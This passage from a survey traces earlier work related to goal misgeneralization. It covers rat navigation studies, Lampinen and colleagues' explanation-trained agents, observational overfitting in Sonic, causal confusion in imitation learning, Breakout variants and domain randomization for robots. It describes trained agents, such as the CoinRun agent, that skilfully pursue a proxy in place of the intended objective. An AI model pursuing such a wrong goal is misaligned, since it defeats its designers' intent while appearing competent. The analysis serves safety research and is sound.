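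### Rats and a simulated rat

Animal psychologists had tested what rats learn when the training target is ambiguous. In the Morris water maze, a rat swims in a circular pool until it finds a platform it can climb onto. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review, describes a "dual-solution" version in which a visibly marked platform stays in the same place throughout training. The rat can learn to swim either to the marked platform or to that part of the pool. The researchers then move the platform and watch where the rat goes first.

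*Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking* describes an experiment of this kind. During training, the researchers sometimes hid the marker, so the rats also had to learn the platform's location from more distant landmarks. When the researchers moved the marked platform to the opposite side of the pool, about half of the healthy rats swam directly to it. The others swam to its old position first, then to the new one. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning locations, all went directly to the new position. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes a related experiment in which healthy rats lingered at the old location and so did worse than the brain-damaged rats on the first trial after a move.

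Sukumar, Rengaswamy and Chakravarthy (2012), in *Modeling the Contributions of Basal Ganglia and Hippocampus to Spatial Navigation*, used reinforcement learning to model the competition between two navigation systems in a rat. One system responded to the sight of the platform, and the other worked out the rat's position from 24 poles around the pool. The simulated rat received a reward of 1 for reaching the platform and −1 for bumping into the pool wall. Each system had its own critic, and at any moment the system whose critic predicted more reward controlled the rat. After they moved the platform, the simulated rat first went to the old location, which no longer gave a reward. Their model predates the moved-coin experiments by nine years.

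This result closely matches how Langosco and colleagues' mouse behaved, but it is weaker as prior art. Sukumar and colleagues built both strategies into their model, so their result could not show that a general-purpose network would learn one of them from ambiguous rewards. When the platform was moved, the real rats that visited the old location also went on to the new one, which suggests that they still wanted the platform and had used its location as a guide. The CoinRun agent, however, kept going after passing the coin.

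Like the safety researchers, the psychologists were asking which of two rules a learner had picked up when both had worked in training. They called the two groups of rats "place-responders" and "cue-responders". These names describe strategies, neither of which counts as a mistake.

### Parallel work from late 2021

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest match among agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. It appeared in December 2021, seven months after the first preprint on the moved coin, so it is parallel work rather than prior art. Both papers were published at ICML in 2022.

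Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to pick the odd one out of four objects in a room. In one experiment, the correct object in every training episode was unique in colour, shape and texture, and an agent could use any of these features to find it. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use. Agents with ordinary training tended to choose by colour, which Lampinen and colleagues described as the simplest feature.

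They then changed the agents' preference without changing the reward. During training, some agents also learned to predict short explanations of the task, and each agent's explanations mentioned only one of the three features, such as shape. All three features still led to the reward equally well. In the test, these agents chose according to the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time. Each condition had only three training runs, but the effect held for all three features.

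In a harder task, the agents could resolve the ambiguity themselves. Only one feature earned reward in each episode, and that feature changed between episodes. In each of three practice trials, the agent could change one object's colour, shape or texture and see whether choosing the resulting odd one out earned a reward. In a fourth trial, worth ten times as much, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations worked out how to experiment, while those without explanations could not learn the task. The CoinRun agent had no memory and could not move the coin, so it could not have run such an experiment.

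Lampinen and colleagues called the agents' preference for colour a bias and the training features "confounded", meaning that they always occurred together. They also drew a comparison with "shortcut" features, which are easy to learn but do not fully solve a task. They identified the mechanism as clearly as Langosco and colleagues did, and had a remedy, but classified the problem as one of learning causal structure.

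### Whether a colour bias is a wrong goal

The main argument for treating these earlier results as goal misgeneralization is that the behaviour can be identical. If Hill and colleagues had intended "dax" to mean "pencil", an agent that went past the blue pencil to the black fork would have skilfully pursued the wrong target, because nothing in training had separated the target from its colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* says that goal misgeneralization occurred in the maze if the designer intended the goal to be a line, though the network and the agent's route are the same whatever the designer intended.

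One objection is that the intention matters because it determines whether there is a right answer. CoinRun has one, because the reward function gives 10 points for touching the coin wherever it is. Hill and colleagues' training did not indicate whether a blue pencil or a black fork was the better match for "dax", so an agent that chose the fork made no error. Psychologists likewise do not regard a child's shape bias as a fault. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* describes an account in which such biases help people learn words by ruling out unlikely meanings.

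Another objection is that a bias is a general tendency, whereas a goal belongs to a particular agent. The image-recognition networks in that study had a shape bias but did not pursue goals. Agents with the same bias can also have different goals. The 2023 study of colour channels showed that two maze agents might both pick the yellow gem, one because it looks for green and the other because it looks for red.

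The second objection correctly distinguishes "colour bias" from "wrong goal". A bias helps explain why training produces one goal instead of another, and the goal shows up in the trained agent's behaviour. But this does not disqualify Hill and colleagues' experiment, because their agents acted on the bias by walking to one object and leaving the other.

The first objection is more serious, but it applies equally to the colour-or-shape maze, where nothing in training showed whether the agent was meant to look for yellow things or for lines. If that maze counts as a demonstration of goal misgeneralization, so does the "dax" experiment, which came out more than three years before Langosco and colleagues' first preprint. If neither counts, their claim to the first demonstration rests on their other experiments, such as those with the coin and the cheese, where the reward function determined the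 right answer. Either way, Hill and colleagues were studying how agents learn words and did not identify the behaviour as a distinct kind of failure, so their work does not refute the claim to the first *explicit* demonstration.

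## Earlier agents that acted on the wrong cue

Hill and colleagues' agents had to walk to one of two objects, so the feature they relied on also decided where they went. Most agents also need signals to work out how to reach a target, such as when to jump or brake, and these signals can mislead them too. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups published experiments in which trained agents acted on a misleading signal or failed after a small change to a game. Two of these groups explained the failure in much the same way as goal misgeneralization was later explained.

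### A wrong target and a wrong cue

In a platform game, an agent might always reach a certain pit 12 seconds into the level. A network could learn to jump when it sees the pit, or when the clock on the screen shows 12. Both rules earn the same reward. In a new level, where the pit comes after 15 seconds, an agent that relies on the clock jumps too early, lands, and walks into the pit. This is a capability failure, because the agent was heading for the right place but used the wrong cue.

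The CoinRun agent must have chosen its jumps by looking at the pits and enemies, because it still cleared them after the coin had moved. Moving the coin broke only the link between going right and earning the reward. This agent and the one in the clock example had both learned to rely on a proxy, but the new CoinRun levels still supplied a usable signal for each move, unlike the new level in the clock example.

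Capability failures and goal misgeneralization may need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of its environment and of reward. Improving the environment model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model were wrong, the same improvement could make the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

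### The clock in *Sonic*

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving right, until the agents earned about 5,000 points. They then tested the agents on 11 unseen levels. Saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner. The game always responds the same way to the same moves, so in a familiar level the timer is a good guide to where the character is and what comes next. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which track progress too because they slide backward as the character runs forward.

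The researchers then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000 points in training. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the small Atari network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA-CNN. The standard deviation across training runs was about 40, so the gain is probably real, but it is modest. Test reward stayed far below training reward, and even allowing for differences in how the two were measured, the scoreboard seems to explain only a small part of the failure on new levels.

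This benchmark rewarded moving right, so moving right was the intended objective here, whereas in CoinRun it was a proxy. These results give no sign that the agents pursued a different goal. Song and colleagues published rewards and saliency maps but did not describe what the agents did in the new levels.

### Changing only the irrelevant part

Levels of a real game differ in many ways, so a drop in score can have several causes. Song and colleagues therefore built tasks in which only the irrelevant part of the observation varied. They wrote what the agent observes in context $\theta$ as

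$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\left(f(s),\ g_\theta(s)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the task, such as the positions of the objects. The function $f$ turns the state into the useful part of the observation and is the same in every context. The function $g_\theta$ turns the state into the irrelevant part, in a different way for each context, and $h$ joins the two parts. In *Sonic*, $f$ would draw the character and the monsters, and $g_\theta$ would draw the clouds. The task's rules and reward never change.

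Their simplest task was a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the agent steers a list of numbers towards zero without using too much effort. The best action is a fixed matrix $P$ multiplied by the state $s$. The agent does not see $s$ directly. It sees 100 useful numbers, $W_c s$, and 1,000 irrelevant ones, $W_\theta s$. Both matrices scramble the state without losing any information, so that $W_c^\top W_c$ and $W_\theta^\top W_\theta$ are both the identity. If the agent trains in a single context, it can use any rule of the form

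$$a = \alpha\, P\, W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha)\, P\, W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s)$$

Every value of $\alpha$ gives the best action, $a = Ps$, in training. With $\alpha = 1$ the agent uses only the useful numbers, and with $\alpha = 0$ only the irrelevant ones. In a new context $\theta'$, the irrelevant numbers become $W_{\theta'} s$, and the second term becomes $(1-\alpha)\,P\,W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'}\,s$, which generally has little to do with the right action. Only the rule with $\alpha = 1$ works in every context, but all the rules get the same training reward.

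Song and colleagues proved for a one-step version of the task that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, cannot remove the irrelevant component left by random starting weights, so a generalization gap must appear. In their experiments on the full task, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

Adding or widening layers made the policy generalize better in this task. A stack of linear layers can compute nothing that a single one cannot, so the extra size must have changed which solution training found. Song and colleagues call this implicit regularization, which is a form of inductive bias. Larger networks also often generalized better in simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole, though the effect depended on other details of the network.

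They also tested networks designed for images. They turned the state of a simulated task into a picture, half of it useful and half irrelevant, and the three networks they compared came out in the same order as they had on CoinRun. Then they removed the useful half, so that an agent could succeed only by memorizing each context:

| Network | Parameters | Contexts memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Small Atari network | 600,000 | 30, but not 50 |
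| IMPALA-CNN | 622,000 | 2, but not 5 |
| Larger IMPALA-CNN | 823,000 | Fewer than 2 |

The network with the most parameters memorized the least. This complicates Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger networks memorized more mazes. But size alone did not prevent memorization. Song and colleagues trained sixteen networks on 100 ordinary CoinRun levels, including several large ones developed for image recognition. All of them scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on the training levels and between 2.5 and 6.5 on new ones. The researchers also looked for a measurement during training that would predict this gap, but the standard ones from image recognition were too loose to explain why larger networks generalized better.

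Song and colleagues had identified the mechanism. Their remark that an agent "can use any features that are correlated with progress" applies to the end of a CoinRun level as well as to a clock. But they treated the problem as a kind of overfitting and tried to fix it through network design. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still described it this way, as a case where many policies fit the observed data but few generalize.

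The synthetic tasks in these studies were also unlikely to produce a competent agent with the wrong goal, because an agent that relies on the irrelevant numbers receives scrambled information in a new context and acts erratically.

### A driver that waits for its own brake light

The agents in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) learned by behavioural cloning, without any reward. In this method, a network learns from recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see, and then acts on its predictions. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparison with a reward function, so their definition does not directly cover such agents. Shah and colleagues deliberately worded theirs to cover any kind of learner.

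The paper opens with an example in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that can see it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

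An invented example shows why an agent might rely on the light. Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames and includes 100 stops of 30 frames each, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it makes 200 errors and is 98% accurate on the recording. But a car that follows this rule from a moving start never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

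De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown) and two simulated control problems, MountainCar (driving an underpowered car out of a valley) and Hopper (a one-legged robot). They trained experts by reinforcement learning and recorded them. One group of imitators learned from the ordinary observations. Another group also saw the previous action, which they printed as a small number in the corner of the Atari pictures. Both groups used the same networks and recordings.

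Both groups of imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. When they played themselves, the imitators with ordinary observations approached the expert's reward as the number of recordings grew. The imitators that saw the previous action needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the held-back actions better than the other group but earned less reward.

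The researchers had added the previous action on purpose, but they also cited a case where it came in naturally. Wang and colleagues had trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-back actions (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
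| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information predicted better but drove only about half as far. Collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is the more striking result. De Haan and colleagues treat an imitator getting worse with extra information as the telltale symptom of what they call causal misidentification.

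They also showed that a recording may not contain enough information to identify the right cue. In MountainCar, they measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two variables the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, which it did not use, carried 0.654. Once the previous state and action were known, none of the three added more than 0.027 bits, so statistical analysis of the recording could not distinguish the two variables the expert used from the previous action.

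Their remedy was to train one network to imitate the expert using randomly chosen subsets of the inputs, so that it contained a different policy for each subset. They then let these policies act, and used either the total reward of each attempt or the expert's advice to work out which inputs to keep. On MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the right inputs within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the printed number. Letting the policies act works here because it breaks the link between the expert's previous action and its next one.

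De Haan and colleagues' result on imitation learning applies only partly to reinforcement learning. They also tested GAIL, an imitation method in which the agent practises in the environment and training pushes its behaviour towards the expert's. On Hopper, seeing the previous action did not significantly change GAIL's performance, although GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to learn. An agent that learns by trial and error would likewise usually find out in training that waiting for the brake light to come on before braking causes crashes. The CoinRun agent also practised in the environment, but the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

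The failures were capability failures. The car in the example doesn't stop for a pedestrian, and the agents in the games earn low rewards with no sign of pursuing a different aim. An imitator that repeats its own last action also differs from Shah and colleagues' agent, which followed a misleading partner. Both copy, but only following a partner past obstacles takes skill and leads to a particular place.

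Later researchers kept the label and worked on remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied imitators that can infer the expert's previous action from a series of observations, which it called the copycat problem. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, proposed finding the misleading inputs by varying the starting state, and *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where humans look. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), another study found the same confusion in reward functions that robots had learned from people's preferences, even with large numbers of comparisons. That is closer to a wrong goal, because a reward function determines what an agent learns to pursue, but here the reward itself is wrong.

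### Breakout with a few extra lines

Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, give an especially clear example of an agent losing its skill. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. They trained an agent with A3C, an actor-critic method like PPO, until it scored about 300. They then made small changes to the picture that did not affect how the game works, and tested the agent without further training.

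To find out whether the agent had lost the ability to play or could not make sense of the new pictures, they trained a separate network to redraw each new picture in the style of the original game. The agent then played the changed game from the redrawn pictures:

| Change to the picture | Score, changed picture | Score, redrawn picture |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle in a fixed place | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves now and then | 0 | 300 |
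| Green lines in the background | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left side | 0 | 338 |

The agent scored 0 to 3, which means it hardly ever hit a brick. It could still play, since the same network scored at least 300 once the pictures looked familiar. Further training on the changed game was no faster than training a new agent from scratch.

Gamrian and Goldberg also trained an agent on the first level of the racing game Road Fighter, where it scored over 10,000. It scored 0 on each of the next three levels, which have the same rules but different scenery and road widths. When a network redrew the images from those levels, the agent scored 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. It could again drive fast, stay on the road and recover from crashes, but it now steered around the colourful bonus cars, which are worth 1,000 points each. The network had redrawn them in red, like the ordinary cars the agent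 had learned to avoid.

Gamrian and Goldberg could see the redrawn pictures the agent received, and they correctly attributed its avoidance of valuable targets to errors by the redrawing network. A viewer who saw only the original game would see a skilful driver avoiding those targets, which looks like goal misgeneralization. In the CoinRun experiment, by contrast, the agent received an accurate picture of the coin and still ran past it.

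### Which bricks the agent aimed for

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, also trained A3C on Breakout and tested it on variants, but their variants changed the layout. They moved the paddle up a few pixels, put a wall in the middle of the screen, made a group of bricks reappear in random places, or replaced the bricks with three balls to juggle. They compared A3C with their own system, which learned rules about how objects affect one another and used them to plan its moves. With the paddle moved, A3C averaged 0.60 points and their system 41.42. With the wall in place, A3C averaged 9.55 and their system 35.22.

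Kansky and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of lost skill than the results with redrawn pictures. They did not report how A3C scored on standard Breakout, so it is unclear how skilled the agent was to begin with. It had trained on only 200,000 frames, compared with 43 million for Gamrian and Goldberg's agent. The scores also varied widely, and the average of 0.60 had a standard deviation of about 20.

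Another of their tests is more relevant to goals because it showed which bricks the agent aimed for. They trained both systems on a version of Breakout in which six colours of brick were worth +1 and two were worth −1, with the −1 bricks scattered at random. In the test, all the +1 bricks were on one side and all the −1 bricks on the other. An agent that had learned which colours earned reward should aim for the +1 side. Their own system did, and averaged 5.77. A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.80, or 1.55 when it also received information about the objects in the picture.

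An agent with no preference might still have had a consistent aim. If about a third of the bricks in training were bad, an agent that kept the ball in play and hit every colour equally often would have gained an average of a third of a point per brick. With half of the bricks bad, as in the test, the same behaviour would produce a score near zero. "Hit any brick" would then be a proxy that earned reward in training but not in the test.

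But a clumsy agent that rarely hit any bricks would also score near zero, and Kansky and colleagues did not publish a separate count of the bricks A3C hit. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of doing the intended task in the new environment. That is hard to check here, and A3C may never have learned to aim the ball. Kansky and colleagues concluded instead that A3C had not learned the causes of reward.

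### The later explanation in earlier terms

Shah and colleagues begin their account of misgeneralization with two sets of network weights that do equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. Inductive bias and chance, such as the random starting weights, determine which set training finds. Song and colleagues had published an exact instance of this almost three years earlier, with the algebra worked out, in their family of rules with different values of $\alpha$. Some months before that, De Haan and colleagues had made the related point that a network can rely on a mere correlate without harm until the test data no longer resemble the training data.

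Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goal misgeneralization can look like the problems that arise when image classifiers and similar systems rely on unreliable features. In their view, reinforcement learning adds a way to tell capabilities from goals. Capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what it rewards.

The 2019 papers had no such division. In Song and colleagues' synthetic tasks, the environment's dynamics and reward stayed the same across contexts, and de Haan and colleagues' imitators did not learn from reward. Both groups asked only whether the network had picked the right inputs. Neither they nor the two Breakout papers described a competent agent pursuing a different goal.

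A careful reader of Song and colleagues (2019) could have predicted that a CoinRun agent might ignore the coin. But the examples in these papers gave little reason to expect that the agent would still play well after the coin was moved.

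## Domain randomization and the transfer of robot policies from simulation

Gamrian and Goldberg's agent could no longer play Breakout once a few lines appeared in the background. Robotics researchers face the same fragility because they usually train policies in a simulator. Learning by trial and error takes so many attempts that it would be slow on a real robot and would sometimes break it. But no simulator reproduces friction, lighting and sensor delays exactly, so a policy can come to rely on details that differ in the real world. The move from simulator to robot is known as sim-to-real transfer.

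Domain randomization prepares a policy for transfer to the real world by training it in many randomly varied versions of the simulator, in the hope that the real world will resemble one of them. If the lighting changes between episodes, for example, the policy cannot learn to rely on a particular shadow. In principle, this could also stop an agent from learning a proxy instead of its intended objective, but only if the researcher varies the features that make the two correlate.

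### Averaging over many simulators

The basic algorithm adds one step to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. Draw a value for each of the simulator's adjustable parameters, such as friction and mass, from a chosen range.
2. Run an episode with those values.
3. Update the policy from the rewards it received.
4. Draw new values and repeat.

The policy usually does not receive the values. In the terms of the contextual formalism, each draw is a context that the agent cannot see, and Ndir and colleagues describe domain randomization in much this way. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a policy to increase its expected return across all the draws:

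$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho_\mu}\left[R(\pi, \mu)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of simulator parameters, $\rho_\mu$ is the distribution they are drawn from, and $R(\pi, \mu)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under parameters $\mu$. The return is averaged over all draws of $\mu$, so a trick that works at only one level of friction raises the average little.

Suppose a robot arm has to push a disc to a marked spot on a flat surface. In the original simulator the surface is rough, the disc is red, and the spot is always at the right-hand edge. The researcher then randomizes the surface between rough and slippery, and the disc between red and blue, with equal odds. The table shows whether each of four invented policies succeeds (1) or fails (0).

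| Policy | Rough, red | Rough, blue | Slippery, red | Slippery, blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pushes hard, looks for something red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Adjusts its push, looks for something red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adjusts its push, looks for a disc, takes it to the marked spot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusts its push, looks for a disc, takes it to the right-hand edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

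All four policies succeed in the original simulator. Randomizing friction and colour reveals the flaws in the first two but cannot distinguish the last two, however many episodes the arm practises, because the spot is at the right-hand edge in every episode. The coin's fixed position in CoinRun causes the same problem. If the spot moved among four places with equal probability, the last policy's average would fall to 0.25.

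The example also shows why randomization can make a task harder. The arm cannot sense how slippery the table is, so a policy with no memory of how the disc has responded has to compromise between the two tables, like Irpan and Song's robots under varying gravity.

### The first transfers: a drone, a detector and a puck

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone to fly through indoor corridors without hitting anything. They built nine simulated hallways for training and randomized the wall textures, lights and furniture. The drone saw one camera image at a time, divided into a 41 by 41 grid, and flew towards the square it rated highest. It had no destination. Its reward at each step increased with its distance from the nearest obstacle, up to a limit, and was zero for a collision.

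They then flew it in two university buildings. In one, it collided 6 times over 164 metres, while a version that had learned only to recognize free space collided 13 times over nearly the same distance. In the other building, where the corridors were narrower, it collided 4 times over about 54 metres and the other version collided 7 times. In a separate test on real photographs with depth measurements, the network trained on random textures recognized free space better than one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a hallway in one of the test buildings. Variety mattered more than realism in this test, but recognizing free space is only part of flying.

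In one flight, the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it. Sadeghi and Levine explain that the training hallways contained no such doors. The drone was heading for what looked like open space, which in training had always been open. The crash was a capability failure, since the drone still appeared to be trying to avoid obstacles but relied on a wrong cue.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to perception. Their network learned to estimate an object's position on a table from a single camera image. It trained on simulated images labelled with the true position, and it neither learned from reward nor chose actions. They trained a detector for each of eight geometric shapes. The simulator gave every surface a random texture, so the network had to find its object by size and shape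 rather than colour. By contrast, Hill and colleagues' "dax" agents learned from a pencil that was always black, so they could rely on its colour.

On real webcam images the detectors were accurate to about 1.5 centimetres. Using their positions, ordinary motion-planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter. The experiments also showed how much the choice of randomization matters:

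- Accuracy fell substantially when the training pictures used fewer than 1,000 different textures.
- Detectors trained without other objects on the table were off by an average of 7.2 centimetres when other objects were present, compared with 1.8 centimetres for the full method.
- A common failure during training was to place every object at the centre of the table. Tobin and colleagues avoided it by making the network learn more slowly.

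An arm guided by the detector with the 7.2-centimetre error might have reached smoothly for the wrong place. The fault would have been in perception, much as it was when Gamrian and Goldberg's racing agent avoided bonus cars that another network had coloured red. Tobin and colleagues did not observe this because they ran the grasping trials with two of their most accurate detectors.

Peng and colleagues randomized physics instead of appearance. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target position on a table, and they varied 95 parameters between or within simulated runs. Puck friction ranged from 0.1 to 5, and the mass of each part of the arm ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its normal value. The reward was 0 at each step when the puck was within 7 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise.

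| Policy | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 0% | 10 |
| Randomization, no memory | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, last eight states and actions as input | 70% | 20 |
| Randomization, learned memory | 89% | 28 |

The difference between the first two rows is the fair measure of what randomization contributed, since the policy in the last row also had memory. There were few trials, but a difference between 0% and 67% is hard to attribute to chance. Some of the 95 parameters mattered more than others. When Peng and colleagues trained the policy with memory but held friction fixed, its success rate on the real arm fell to 48%, and without simulated sensor noise it fell to 25%. The fully randomized policy with memory still succeeded in 91% of attempts when they stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid.

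### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. If they are too narrow, the real robot falls outside them, and if they are too wide from the start, the policy may never learn the task. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, using a method they called automatic domain randomization.

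Policy training starts with a single simulator set to values measured on the real robot, so each parameter's range begins as a single value. From time to time, the algorithm fixes one parameter at one end of its range, draws the others as usual, and counts how many goals the policy reaches in the episode. Once it has enough counts for that end, it averages them. The range widens by a fixed step if the average is at or above a high threshold, narrows if it is at or below a low threshold, and otherwise stays the same.

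As an example with invented numbers, suppose the friction range starts at 1.0 to 1.0, the step is 0.1, and the thresholds are 20 and 10 goals per episode. With friction fixed at the upper end, the policy averages 24 goals, so the upper end moves to 1.1. The policy then averages 15, which is between the two thresholds, so the range stays the same while training continues. Once the policy averages 20, the upper end moves to 1.2. If the policy then averages only 8, the upper end moves back to 1.1. The range of object colours can widen in the same way, starting from one shade of red, if the simulator codes colour as a number. The range of target positions will never widen unless someone has put target position on the list of parameters.

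Akkaya and colleagues first compared the methods on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand to one given orientation after another, up to 50 times. They summarized how widely a simulator varied by averaging the logarithms of the widths of its $d$ ranges:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

where $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the two ends of the range for parameter $i$. The policy with the widest ranges scored 0.393 on this measure and the one with the narrowest scored −0.881, which means the ranges were typically about 3.6 times as wide. The first averaged 32.0 successes on the real hand and the second 1.4. A policy trained on hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. One trained automatically for the same time, with the same computing power, averaged 40.5 and 13.3.

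Standard software worked out the moves to solve the Rubik's Cube, and the hand had to carry them out one at a time. Each step was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top, and a full solution took 43 steps. The policy with hand-chosen ranges completed 1.8 steps on average. The best policy with automatically chosen ranges, trained over several months, averaged 26.8 and completed the whole sequence in two of ten trials. Both used a cube with internal sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the best policy relied on cameras for these angles too, it averaged 12.8 steps and never completed the sequence.

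This policy had a memory and seems to have used it to infer the cube's properties. In simulation, its average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds, over the early flips of an episode, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory. A separate small network predicted from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy. Akkaya and colleagues call this meta-learning, but define it as learning about the environment's dynamics, because each policy had only one kind of task. Training never required the policy to revise what it had learned about its task.

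### What varied and what stayed fixed

The four studies varied a great deal, but mostly the same kinds of thing.

| Study | What learned | What the simulator randomized | What paid off in training | How the system knew its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Levine | Drone policy | Textures, lights, furniture, camera height and angle | Keeping clear of obstacles | It had no destination |
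| Tobin and colleagues | Object detector | Textures, lights, camera, image noise, object positions, other objects on the table | Estimating the object's true position | Separate detector for each object |
| Peng and colleagues | Pushing policy | Masses, friction, damping, table height, motor strength, timing, sensor noise | Having the puck at the target | Target position as an input |
| Akkaya and colleagues | Hand policy | Cube size, friction, gravity, delays, random disturbances, sensor noise | Getting closer to the goal and reaching it, without dropping the cube | Goal orientation and face angles as inputs |

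Akkaya and colleagues also trained a vision network on randomized lights, materials and camera positions. The randomization reduced its error in estimating the real cube's orientation from about 129 degrees to about 8 degrees.

In all four, the rule for rewarding or correcting the system stayed the same while appearance or dynamics changed. In the last two, the target also changed from episode to episode, but the policy received it as an input. Peng and colleagues' arm received the target's coordinates, and its reward depended on them, whereas the CoinRun agent had to discover from its rewards that the coin mattered.

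Because the target varies, a policy pursuing some wrong goals would earn very little reward in training. In the real-world trials, the target could be anywhere in a square 30 centimetres across. A policy that ignored its instructions and always pushed the puck to the centre would land within 7 centimetres of the target only about 17% of the time. Peng and colleagues also used hindsight experience replay, which further encouraged their policy to use the target input. This technique takes a stored episode, treats a place the puck reached as if it had been the target, and recalculates the reward. The same push then counts as a success for one target and a failure for another, and the policy can distinguish these cases only by using the target input.

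A stated target also makes behaviour easier to interpret, as the hand's mistakes show. Akkaya and colleagues report that it sometimes turned the wrong face of the cube by accident, and that their best policies usually turned the face back and resumed the original step without any new instruction. If the hand had learned to pursue something else, undoing the turn would have served no purpose.

### Where a wrong goal could still hide

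Giving the policy the target does not help if part of the target never varies. When the cube's faces were aligned, the next training goal was always a flip or a turn of the top face, never a turn of a side face. The rules "turn the face whose angle has to change" and "turn the top face in the direction given" would therefore have earned the same reward. Only a goal of turning a side face would distinguish them. Akkaya and colleagues had found top-face turns far easier and broke every solution down into flips and top-face turns, so the hand never needed to turn a side face. It could have learned the top-face rule without affecting the results.

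A sim-to-real test is also poorly suited to revealing such a rule. It changes the physics and the camera images but keeps the task the same, so a proxy that coincided with the target in the simulator will usually still coincide with it on the real robot. If a policy did pursue a wrong target, this would probably be hard to recognize in the results. Peng and colleagues' best policy failed in about 11% of its real trials, but a success rate does not distinguish a puck that slid too far from one carefully delivered to the wrong place.

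Drones like Sadeghi and Levine's have no stated destination, so they avoid this ambiguity, but a user who wanted one to go somewhere would have to add a target. Sadeghi and Levine suggested having a higher-level controller choose among the directions the network predicted were safe. Most targets in these early systems also came from outside the network, as coordinates or the output of planning software. Robots that take orders in ordinary language have to work out the target themselves.

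### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models are networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and produce a robot's movements. Most of the models in the tests below, including OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, learned mainly by imitating recordings of robots doing the tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) also describes these general-purpose policies as trained by imitation on large datasets. Like de Haan and colleagues' imitators, such models fall only under Shah and colleagues' broader definition of goal misgeneralization.

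A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The models score above 90% on it, but its test tasks are the training tasks with tiny changes to the objects' starting positions. Two extended versions from 2025 change more.

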